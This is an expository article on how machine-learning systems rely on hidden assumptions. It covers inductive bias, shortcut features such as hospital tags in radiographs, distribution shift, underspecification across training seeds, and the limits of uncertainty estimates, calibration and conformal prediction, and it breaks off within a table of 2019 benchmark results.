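# Exposing hidden assumptions in learned systems with uncertainty estimates, audits and explicit world models

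## What a learned system assumes, and when an assumption is hidden

Machine learning makes computer programs from examples. To build a program that recognises arthritis of the knee, an engineer collects several thousand radiographs (X-ray images), labels each one "arthritis" or "no arthritis", and runs a procedure to find a rule that predicts the labels from the images. She does not write down what a diseased joint looks like. The rule the procedure finds is a learned system, and its purpose is to label radiographs that were not among the examples.

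To do that, the system has to go beyond its data, which requires some assumption about how new cases resemble old ones. Engineers state a few of these assumptions, but others enter unnoticed, and a system can rely on a false one and still score well on its tests. Researchers have several ways to expose hidden assumptions, including uncertainty estimates, audits of the system's behaviour and internal workings, and world models that people can read.

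### Many rules fit the same data

Training requires a set of possible rules and a procedure for picking one. In a neural network, every rule is the same long formula with different values for its adjustable numbers, called parameters. The procedure starts from arbitrary values and changes them step by step to reduce a loss, a number that grows with the system's mistakes. For examples (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the goal is to find the parameters θ that minimize the sum ℓ(x₁, y₁; θ) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; θ), where ℓ is the loss on a single example.

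A finite set of data points does not determine a single rule. The line y = x passes through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. Multiplying the added term by a constant c changes the prediction at 3 to 3 + 6c, which can be any number. Anyone who predicts 3 is therefore relying on a preference for straight lines, not on the three points alone. A thousand points would leave the same problem, because we can always add a term that is zero at all of them.

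The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in general form, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) restates it. Mitchell calls the set of rules that agree with every example the version space. Because all of these rules fit the examples, the examples alone cannot determine which one to choose. A bare list of the examples also fits, but it predicts nothing beyond them. To choose a rule, a learning system needs an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its training data equally well. "Bias" is a neutral term here. Mitchell's useful biases include knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the data came from, and a preference for simplicity.

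The *Technical Note* on bias and stability uses Rendell's 1986 distinction between two kinds of inductive bias. A learner with an exclusive bias never considers certain rules, while a learner with a preferential bias considers them but favours others. Data can overcome even a strong preference if a rival rule is substantially more accurate, but no amount of data will lead a learner to a rule that its bias excludes.

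Tasks also differ in how much bias they require. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) builds on a measure based on the probability that a rule fitting the training examples also does well on new ones. When rules that do both are rare, the system needs a lot of bias to find one. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that small samples and complex problems call for stronger assumptions.

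### Where assumptions enter

Some assumptions enter before any computing, when somebody decides what the label means. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of networks that predict how knee osteoarthritis will develop. The studies used nine definitions of "progression". Eight of the studies took surgery, chiefly knee replacement, as the sign that the disease had advanced, and their models had the highest scores of any group in the review. But whether a patient has surgery also depends on insurance, access to care, other illnesses and race. A network trained on this label therefore assumes that surgery shows that the disease has advanced, which is only partly true.

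The way the data were collected adds further assumptions. All but one of the 33 studies trained their networks on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research cohort. About 79% of its participants were white, they were younger than typical patients, and the cohort's staff took the images under research protocols that differ from those of an ordinary clinic. Anyone who uses such a network in an ordinary clinic assumes that these differences do not matter.

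The set of rules a system can express is itself an assumption. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the textbook example of a system that can express only straight lines, y = Ax + B, when the truth is y = x². If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the line with the smallest squared error is y = 1/3, which is wrong by 2/3 at either end. More data would bring the system's estimate closer to that line but would not remove the error.

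The objective, the quantity that training reduces, also contains assumptions. The sum above gives every example equal weight, and the usual losses penalise a missed case of arthritis and a false alarm equally. In a screening programme, this treats the two errors as equally harmful, though a missed case may harm the patient far more than a needless second appointment. Few people would notice this assumption when choosing a loss from a software library.

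Last, the training procedure can introduce assumptions that nobody chose. Gillani and colleagues describe a network that received both MRI scans and radiographs of the same knees and ended up ignoring the radiographs. They say the richer three-dimensional scans probably overshadowed the flat images during optimisation. *The Technology of Outrage* describes such accidents as common. It says that when researchers report that a design works well on one kind of data and badly on another, they are noticing the effects of biases they may not fully understand.

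### Hidden assumptions and hidden errors

An assumption is a condition that must hold for a system's outputs to be justified. A hidden assumption is one that nobody stated and that ordinary testing does not check. A hidden error is a mistake caused by a false hidden assumption.

An assumption causes hard-to-trace errors only when it is both hidden and false. Suppose a knee network works only on images in which bone is bright and the background dark, and nobody has ever mentioned this. The assumption is hidden, but it is true and harmless as long as every hospital stores its images that way. It becomes false when someone buys a scanner with the opposite convention. Now suppose the manual requires radiographs of standing patients, and a clinic sends images of patients lying down. That assumption is false and will produce errors, but because it is stated, a reader of the manual can predict them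 and find their cause.

How often people state their assumptions depends on their working habits. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine-learning practitioners for about an hour each and asked them to analyse passages from the documentation of three large language models. They used a definition from informal logic, the study of arguments in everyday language, in which an assumption is a premise that supports some target, whether or not anyone has stated either. In one of their examples, from the report on Google's PaLM 2 model, the only answer to whether the developers had prioritised any groups among the data annotators is "No". If the target was inclusive hiring, that answer relies on unstated premises, such as that the world represents all groups equally by default.

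The practitioners did not agree on what an assumption is. Some described assumptions as "givens" that lie outside the technical work and make it possible. For one developer, the most basic was that numbers can model human behaviour at all. Others saw assumptions as part of the work, in the quality of the data or the specification of the model, where they are easier to examine but also easier to excuse as unavoidable. Almost all the practitioners began projects with less information than they wanted and discovered their assumptions along the way, typically after a surprise. One technical lead described checking whether a feature revealed the answer only after a model had performed better than anyone expected. Practitioners recorded assumptions informally, often as a line in a change log, and another lead admitted forgetting what such lines meant.

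Mothilal and colleagues interviewed only 22 people, selected for their experience with the subject, and 18 of them worked in the Global North, so the interviews cannot show how common these habits are. The researchers also concede that direct questions miss assumptions people do not know they hold. The interviews do point to a weakness in these habits, because a team that investigates only when a result surprises it will not investigate a false assumption that produces a good, ordinary-looking score.

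### Held-out tests and distribution shift

The score usually comes from a held-out test. Before training, the engineer sets aside part of the data, and afterwards she measures the system's accuracy on that part. The test exposes a system that has merely memorised its examples, but it estimates accuracy only on further data from the same source. A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the data, P, and the process that produces the cases met in use, Q. If the system relies on a regularity that holds in P but fails in Q, that regularity raises the held-out score just as it lowered the training loss, so the test can't reveal the assumption that it also holds in Q.

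Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how large the effect can be. They trained networks on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

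The reason was partly that the network could profit from knowing where an image came from. A separate network identified the source of a radiograph correctly more than 99.9% of the time, and simply ranking patients by hospital, without looking at a single lung, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test. On each source taken separately, the jointly trained network managed only 0.805 and 0.733. Its result in Indiana was therefore no collapse in its ability to see pneumonia. The 0.931 had been inflated all along, by a difference between hospitals that the held-out images reproduced. (Indiana had just 39 pneumonia images, so the figure of 0.815 is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885.)

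Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by assembling sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varying only how common pneumonia was at each. Making it about ten times as common at one source as at the other raised the internal score above that of a balanced set, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. A change of hospital does not always lower performance, though, since networks trained at only one source did about as well in Indiana as at that source.

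Later studies found the same pattern with other diseases. In 2020 *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reported that networks lost half their predictive performance when tested on images from another hospital system. In the knee studies that Gillani and colleagues reviewed, the median AUC was 0.81 on internal tests and 0.75 on external ones, though the first median covers 40 results and the second only 10. Five of the studies tested their networks on a held-out site within the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The reviewers did not count these tests as independent evidence because all the Initiative's sites share the same protocols and quality control.

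### The network that reads the hospital's tag

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) opens with a story about an engineer who receives a trained ResNet-50, a widely used type of image network, for detecting knee arthritis in a hospital. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag that appears in the radiographs. The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to what the label stands for.

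An invented example shows why she would not find out. Suppose 500 of 1,000 radiographs carry a specialist hospital's tag, and 450 of those show arthritis, as do 50 of the 500 without a tag. The rule "tag means arthritis" is right for 900 of the 1,000, and it will be right about 90% of the time on any random portion that she holds out. At a clinic that prints no tags, the network would classify every knee as healthy and miss every case of arthritis, but its accuracy would still be 90% if one knee in ten there were arthritic.

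The hidden assumption is that the tag goes with the disease. This was true of the source but is false at the clinic, where each missed knee is a hidden error. A second network that relied on the joint itself might have scored the same 90% on the held-out images, a problem which researchers call underspecification.

The story is hypothetical, although Adebayo and colleagues later built experiments with tagged radiographs around it. It also has real counterparts. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on a system for altering chest radiographs, lists the markers that show the patient's left side as an established source of shortcuts, since they can look different at institutions where a disease is more common than at those where it is less common. *SHORTKIT-ML*, also from 2026, cites a case in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels.

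The engineer could look for the tag with any of three methods. An uncertainty estimate measures how unsure the system is about a given radiograph, for example by comparing the answers of several networks trained separately on the same task. An audit searches the trained network for dependences that its ordinary tests do not reveal. For example, she could paste the tag onto a radiograph of a healthy knee and see whether the answer changes. An explicit world model describes what exists and how it changes in a form that people can read. Here it would cover the state of the joint, the signs that state leaves in an image, and the origin of the tag. A person could then check each claim separately from the network that uses it.

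## When the data leave the choice of assumption open

The network that used the tag and the one that used the joint scored the same on the engineer's held-out images, so her test gave her no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) formally defined this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and looked for it in working systems.

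Their definition concerns a pipeline, which consists of a set of possible predictors F, the training data and the procedure that picks a predictor. The risk of a predictor f on the training distribution P is its average loss on fresh cases from P, written R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], and a held-out test estimates it. Let F* be the set of predictors that the pipeline could return and whose risk on P is close to the lowest achievable. The pipeline is underspecified if F* has many members. This is a problem when they behave differently on another distribution Q, because the pipeline's choice among them does not depend on how they behave on Q.

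In a simple epidemic model with two unknown numbers, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only this difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks, but the first implies that about 30% of the population will be ill at the peak, and the second less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues simulated their data from this kind of model, so the model they fitted was correct, but the forecast still depended on the value of D from which they started the fitting.

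### Structural and underspecified failures

A shortcut can get into a system in two ways. In a structural failure, the shortcut improves the held-out score, so every training run should learn it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things the photograph does not show, in which case the best possible predictor on those data has to use the ink. In an underspecified failure, the image contains enough information to make the shortcut unnecessary. Runs score equally well with or without it, and an arbitrary detail of training determines whether a run uses it.

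Whether the failure in the tagged radiograph example is structural or underspecified depends on how well the joint itself predicts the label. The tag alone gave the right answer for 90% of the radiographs. If no reading of the joint could be right more than 80% of the time, the failure would be structural, because ignoring the tag would lower accuracy. If the tag and the joint each predicted the label perfectly, the data would give no reason to prefer one over the other, and the failure would be underspecified.

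The original example, in which each source of evidence is 90% accurate, is less clear-cut. Suppose the two sources err independently. They agree on 82% of the radiographs and are then almost always right (81 of every 82). On the other 18%, a network using both can only guess, so it is right on 81% + 9% = 90% of all radiographs, the same as with either source alone. But training usually reduces a loss that also rewards well-founded confidence, such as the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This loss is about 0.33 for a network using one source and 0.18 for a network using both, so training would favour including the tag, as in a structural failure, even though the accuracies are equal.

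### Stress tests

A stress test checks one required behaviour on inputs chosen for that purpose. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, draws on the same three kinds.

A subgroup test splits an ordinary test set by a feature and compares the scores between the groups. Among the 1,000 radiographs, 50 show healthy knees with a tag. The tag-reading network gets all 50 wrong, while a network that reads the joint with 90% accuracy gets about five wrong.

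A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way. The new data may come from another camera or hospital, as when Zech and colleagues tested their pneumonia networks on data from Indiana. Researchers may also create shifted data by adding blur or artificial snow to existing images.

A matched-pair test changes one feature of an input that should not affect the output, then checks whether the output changes. An example is pasting the tag onto an image of a healthy knee. Such a test can reveal a dependence that average accuracy hides, for instance when the tag corrects as many answers as it spoils.

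All three work only if somebody already suspects the right feature. If the engineer has never noticed that her images carry tags, she cannot split the images by tag or paste a tag into one.

### Retraining with nothing changed but the seed

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether real pipelines were underspecified by training the same system several times while changing as little as possible, often only the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. The researchers first confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then stress-tested them.

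They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

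The medical experiments started from networks already trained on ImageNet. Ten networks for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, had the same design and were trained on the same retinal photographs from American clinics and Indian hospitals. They differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing network to a new task. Their AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 for the standard test, and small samples vary more by chance, but a comparison that allowed for sample size still gave p = 0.007. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (the agreement between a network's confidence and its share of correct answers) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

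A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Ten networks varied more within some skin types than overall, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance in only one of the four types analysed (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests is not much evidence, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

Their experiment with hospital records best shows how the trained networks differed. Fifteen networks, five seeds for each of three designs, predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients. On held-out data, they scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure based on precision and recall. Hospitals routinely test blood in the morning and test closely watched patients at other times too, so the timing of a test partly reflects what the staff already suspect. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests that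 had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. The changes also reversed some decisions of two networks that differed only in their seed, mostly at different points in the records for each network. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test, so the data did not require the networks to use it.

Language models showed the same pattern. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%. The correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was barely related to accuracy.

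Such differences also make designs harder to compare, because a lucky seed alone may make a new design appear better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that seed variation increases the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model outperforms another.

### How much the data leave open

Statisticians had studied sets of equally good models before 2020. They called them Rashomon sets, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) uses the usual definition, in which the set contains every model in a class whose loss on the data is within a tolerance ε of the best model's. Nobody can list this set for a neural network of ordinary size, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon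 Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) works with the members that repeated training finds. It distinguishes the number of good models from how much their predictions differ and how much they rely on different features. The difference in features matters most for hidden assumptions, and it can exist even when two models give identical answers on all the available data.

Research on Rashomon sets usually concerns disagreement on ordinary cases, as when two equally accurate models give the same defendant different risk ratings. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes reducing this disagreement by correcting outlying labels, repairing local errors with a validation set and reconciling pairs of models that disagree. This makes decisions less arbitrary, but if the validation images carry the same tags as the training images, the models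 may end up agreeing about the tag.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) looks instead at behaviour outside the training distribution and proposes a measure of how underspecified a task is. Let H be the set of all models that a design can express. Let H′ be the largest subset of H in which each model's training risk and validation risk are each below their own small threshold, and any two models almost always give different answers on inputs from outside the training distribution. The degree of underspecification is the ratio of volumes vol(H′)/vol(H).

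Taken literally, the last condition is too strong for yes/no questions, because at least two of any three models must agree on each input. Teney and colleagues train several models together instead of computing the ratio. They penalise the models for responding to the same small changes in an image, and use a second penalty to keep those changes realistic. The number of models that still learn the task indicates how underspecified it is, although the researchers leave a full validation of this count to later work.

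They tried the method on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly, so at least four rules were equally good. Ordinary training produced only models that used the handwritten digit, the easiest picture. These models did no better than chance when only one of the other three pictures was informative. When they trained eight models with the penalties and then fine-tuned them, each picture had at least one model that used it. The best model for each picture reached between 67% and 99.7% accuracy, close to what training directly on that picture achieved.

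This result limits what retraining with new seeds can show. If the runs differ under a stress test, the pipeline is underspecified. But if they all rely on the same shortcut, retraining doesn't show whether the failure is structural or the training procedure consistently selects that shortcut from several rules that fit equally well. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative.

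Teney and colleagues found the same limitation when a classifier had to detect tumours in real tissue images from hospitals absent from its training data. They kept a trained network's internal features fixed and retrained only the final step. Changing the seed made almost no difference, and accuracy at the test hospitals stayed at 68.4%. With the penalties, the best of 12 models averaged 81.6%. The researchers could not identify that model from held-out accuracy and had to use labelled images from the test hospitals, but their trials suggested that 1% of those images would have been enough.

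### Why equal scores do not mean equal assumptions

These results support an argument that one can set out in steps:

1. A held-out score depends only on a system's answers to cases from P.
2. If two features go together in P, a system that relies on one and a system that relies on the other can answer those cases equally well.
3. These systems make different assumptions, because each needs its own feature to go on predicting the label in use.
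4. Equal held-out scores therefore do not show that two systems make the same assumptions.

The argument shows only that such pairs of systems can exist. The further claim that ordinary training produces them rests on experiments. One objection is that this claim is out of date. More varied data would include many tagged healthy knees and untagged arthritic ones, so the two features would no longer go together. A large model pretrained on vast data might also start with such good assumptions that every fine-tuning run reaches the same solution. Teney and colleagues rejected this objection in advance, writing that the missing knowledge cannot come from simply scaling up data and architectures.

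D'Amour and colleagues had already tested a larger image model, pretrained on about 300 million images. It was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every altered set, but its accuracy did not consistently vary less between runs. The standard deviation across runs was lower than ResNet-50's on pixelated images (0.8 points, compared with 2.4) but higher on images with altered contrast (1.9 points, compared with 0.8).

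Some later evidence favours the objection. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models of 14 to 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds, using training runs from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike, but the smallest models' predictions never did. On rare words, the models' predictions differed more after training than before it. All the models are tiny by current standards, and the comparison used text from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't show how far the runs would agree under a distribution shift.

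*Medical Image Segmentation* (Kutlusan and Li, 2026) compared a model pretrained on 142 million everyday images with networks trained from scratch to outline polyps, breast tumours and skin lesions. The pretrained model was no more accurate on held-out images from the training source when all the training data were available, but it did better on all eight test sets from other sources (though one of the eight repeats images from another). Pretraining had evidently supplied better assumptions, as the objection predicts. But this benefit did not show in the held-out scores, which is what the fourth step of the argument would lead us to expect.

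The most direct test of the objection comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained speech model on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks with six seeds. Every run began from identical parameters, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The percentage of words the models got wrong varied by 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The run that did best on the held-out audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. With a decoder four times as large, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points, but that test used only three seeds, and fewer runs tend to show a smaller range.

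Ginjala and colleagues also varied the data, and found that going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the variation between seeds. In 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours, changing the seed affected the differences in error between groups of speakers more than a large change in audio compression did. At 960 hours, with more varied recordings added, this was true in only 6. Variety may therefore matter more than quantity, although a separate comparison meant to isolate the effect of variety was inconclusive. The study tested only one family of models, and only in English.

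How much the seed matters also depends on the pretrained model. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), AUC barely varied between fine-tuning seeds for two pretrained chest radiograph models (a standard deviation of at most 0.001) but varied more for another (0.014). A small spread does not rule out a shortcut that all the runs share, though, and such a shortcut can come from pretraining. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large pretrained models for tissue images and found that their internal features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a tissue sample with samples of another class from the same centre. Larger training sets seem to help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an analysis of 20 such models in which robustness rose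 with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. If a hospital fine-tunes one of these models, the model's features may therefore already encode something like the tag, and every run would start with it, whatever the seed.

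## What an uncertainty estimate measures

Ways to estimate uncertainty include comparing the answers of separately trained networks, computing Bayesian posteriors, calibrating confidence scores and constructing conformal prediction sets. These methods measure different things and depend on different assumptions, though users tend to read all of their results as "how unsure the system is".

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

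Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the process that generated the data. If half of all knees that produce a certain blurred image are arthritic, no rule for reading that image can do better than a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that process, and it arises when several rules fit the examples but give different answers for a new case.

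The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. An MRI scan might settle a case that a radiograph leaves open, so uncertainty that counts as aleatoric for a network given only radiographs may disappear for one that also receives MRI scans. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the usual split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Researchers also disagree about whether more data will always reduce epistemic uncertainty.

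The usual split applies to a group of M models, called members. Let pₘ(y) be the probability that member m gives to label y for a certain image, and let p̄(y) be the average over all members. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no question it is 1 bit when both answers have probability 0.5 and 0 when one answer is certain. The entropy of the averaged prediction then has two parts:

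H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The average entropy of the individual predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total entropy leaves I = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) log₂[pₘ(y)/p̄(y)], which represents epistemic uncertainty. I is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is the average number of bits we would gain about the answer by learning which member's probabilities to use. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give identical probabilities.

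Suppose four networks estimate the probability of arthritis. For a badly blurred radiograph, all four give 0.5. The total uncertainty, the entropy of their average prediction, is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

For a healthy knee with a hospital tag, two networks that rely on the tag give 0.99, and two that rely on the joint give 0.01. The average is again 0.5 and the total uncertainty is again 1 bit. But each network's entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so about 0.92 bits are epistemic. A user who saw only the averaged prediction could not distinguish this case from the blurred image.

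Now suppose all four networks rely on the tag, and all wrongly give 0.99 for the same healthy knee. The total uncertainty is about 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so a mistake that all the networks share doesn't show up in either number.

### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian method replaces the single trained network with a probability distribution over all settings of its parameters θ. The engineer starts from a prior p(θ), which expresses how plausible each setting is before she sees the data D. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), which favours settings that give high probability to the observed labels. To predict a new case, she averages over the posterior:

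p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The output is a probability for each label, and samples from the posterior can serve as the members in the entropy formula. To be consistent, a person who accepts the prior and the model should hold these probabilities after seeing the data. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that this consistency does not usually guarantee how often the resulting statements will be right over repeated use. The probabilities can also mislead if the model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is true.

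The prior matters most when the data can't settle which rule is right. Suppose the only possible rules are "tag" and "joint", and both give the same probability to every label in the training data. Training then doesn't change the relative weights that the prior gave the rules. For a tagged healthy knee, the tag rule gives arthritis a probability of 0.99 and the joint rule 0.01. With equal priors, the averaged prediction is 0.5 and the epistemic part of the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. With a prior of 99% on the tag rule, the prediction is 0.98 and the epistemic part is 0.06 bits. Even a million more radiographs with the same pattern would not change these results.

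Nobody can compute the average exactly for real networks. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, usually one that treats the parameters as independent. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of a trained network and treats its varying answers as samples. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples that approach the true posterior if they run for long enough, but they require a lot of computation. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work from 2021 that used such sampling as a reference and found that approximations requiring less computation often differed from it substantially. A practical Bayesian estimate therefore also assumes that the approximation is close to the true posterior.

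### Deep ensembles

Balaji Lakshminarayanan and two colleagues proposed a simpler method, the deep ensemble, in 2017. Several networks start from different random parameters and train separately on the same task. The ensemble averages their predictions and uses the differences between them to estimate uncertainty. No theorem guarantees that these differences match the size of the error. The method works to the extent that separate training runs find the different rules that fit the data.

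Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, examined why ensembles of separately trained networks often outperform approximate Bayesian methods. They trained image networks from different starting points, then created variants of each trained network by dropout or by changing its parameters in other ways. For each pair of networks, they measured the share of images that the two labelled differently, adjusted for accuracy. The variants gave labels similar to those of the original network, even when their parameters were far from the original values. Separately trained networks disagreed more than the variants did at the same accuracy, and this difference was larger on harder tasks and with stronger networks. Many approximate Bayesian methods explore only the neighbourhood of one solution, so they can miss rules that a network trained from a different starting point would learn.

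Ensembles have become less attractive as developers have turned to fine-tuning large pretrained models. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to be similar, so averaging them helps less, and even a two-member ensemble doubles the computation (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025, *Asymmetric Duos*). The speech models that Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned from identical parameters were an exception, and differed widely on unfamiliar recordings. Zhou and colleagues paired a large model with a much smaller one that had been pretrained separately, and used validation data to learn how much weight to give each. The pairs used 10–20% more computation than the large model alone, and were generally more accurate and better at assigning low confidence to wrong answers.

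An ensemble's estimate also depends on how it averages its members. Some implementations average probabilities, and others average logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If three members give a probability of 0.99 and one gives 0.01, averaging the probabilities gives about 0.75, while averaging the logits gives about 0.91. The entropy formula holds only for averaged probabilities.

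### Calibration and temperature scaling

A network is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

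If a network relies only on the tag, gives every answer a confidence of 99% and is right on 90% of the engineer's held-out images, its ECE is 0.09. Temperature scaling corrects this overconfidence by dividing all the logits by one number, T, before the network converts them into probabilities. The engineer chooses the T that minimises the average negative log probability of the correct labels on held-out images. Here T is about 2.1, which lowers every confidence to 90% and brings the ECE to zero. The answers stay the same, because dividing all the logits by a positive number does not change which is highest.

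The output is a corrected confidence score, which remains reliable only if new cases resemble those the engineer used to choose T. At a clinic that prints no tags, this network would classify every knee as healthy with 90% confidence. If half the knees there were arthritic, it would be right only 50% of the time, and its ECE would be 0.40.

If one knee in ten is arthritic, a network that gives every knee a 10% chance of arthritis is perfectly calibrated, even though it labels every knee healthy and misses every case. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain that calibration constrains confidence only on average, so a system can achieve it by giving every input the overall frequency of each label. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, which rewards predictions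 that separate one case from another.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. In a common version, the engineer sets aside 99 labelled radiographs and gives each a score, such as one minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. For 90% coverage, she uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold. The prediction set for a new radiograph contains every label whose score would not exceed that threshold. It may contain one label, both or neither.

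The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of falling within the threshold. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or its model of the world is false, but a bad network produces larger sets, or sets that are right for some kinds of patients and wrong for others.

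This last possibility is easy to overlook because the 90% is an average over all cases. Of the engineer's 1,000 radiographs, 50 show tagged healthy knees. Suppose the prediction sets never include "healthy" for these 50 but contain the right label for 900 of the other 950. Overall coverage is then the promised 90%, although coverage of the tagged healthy knees is zero. The engineer could set a separate threshold for each group, but she would first have to know that the tag mattered. The new clinic's images are not exchangeable with the hospital's, so the 90% guarantee no longer applies there, even on average.

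### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well several methods estimate uncertainty under distribution shift. They compared an ordinary network's confidence with temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, as well as versions of the last two that change only a network's final layer and need less computation. They did not test conformal prediction.

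The tasks included recognising handwritten digits, sorting newsgroup posts and predicting clicks on online advertisements. The largest image tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet. The researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to these images at five strengths each. They replaced a growing share of the category values in the advertising data with random ones.

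The table gives each method's median ECE across the shifted test sets, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
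| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

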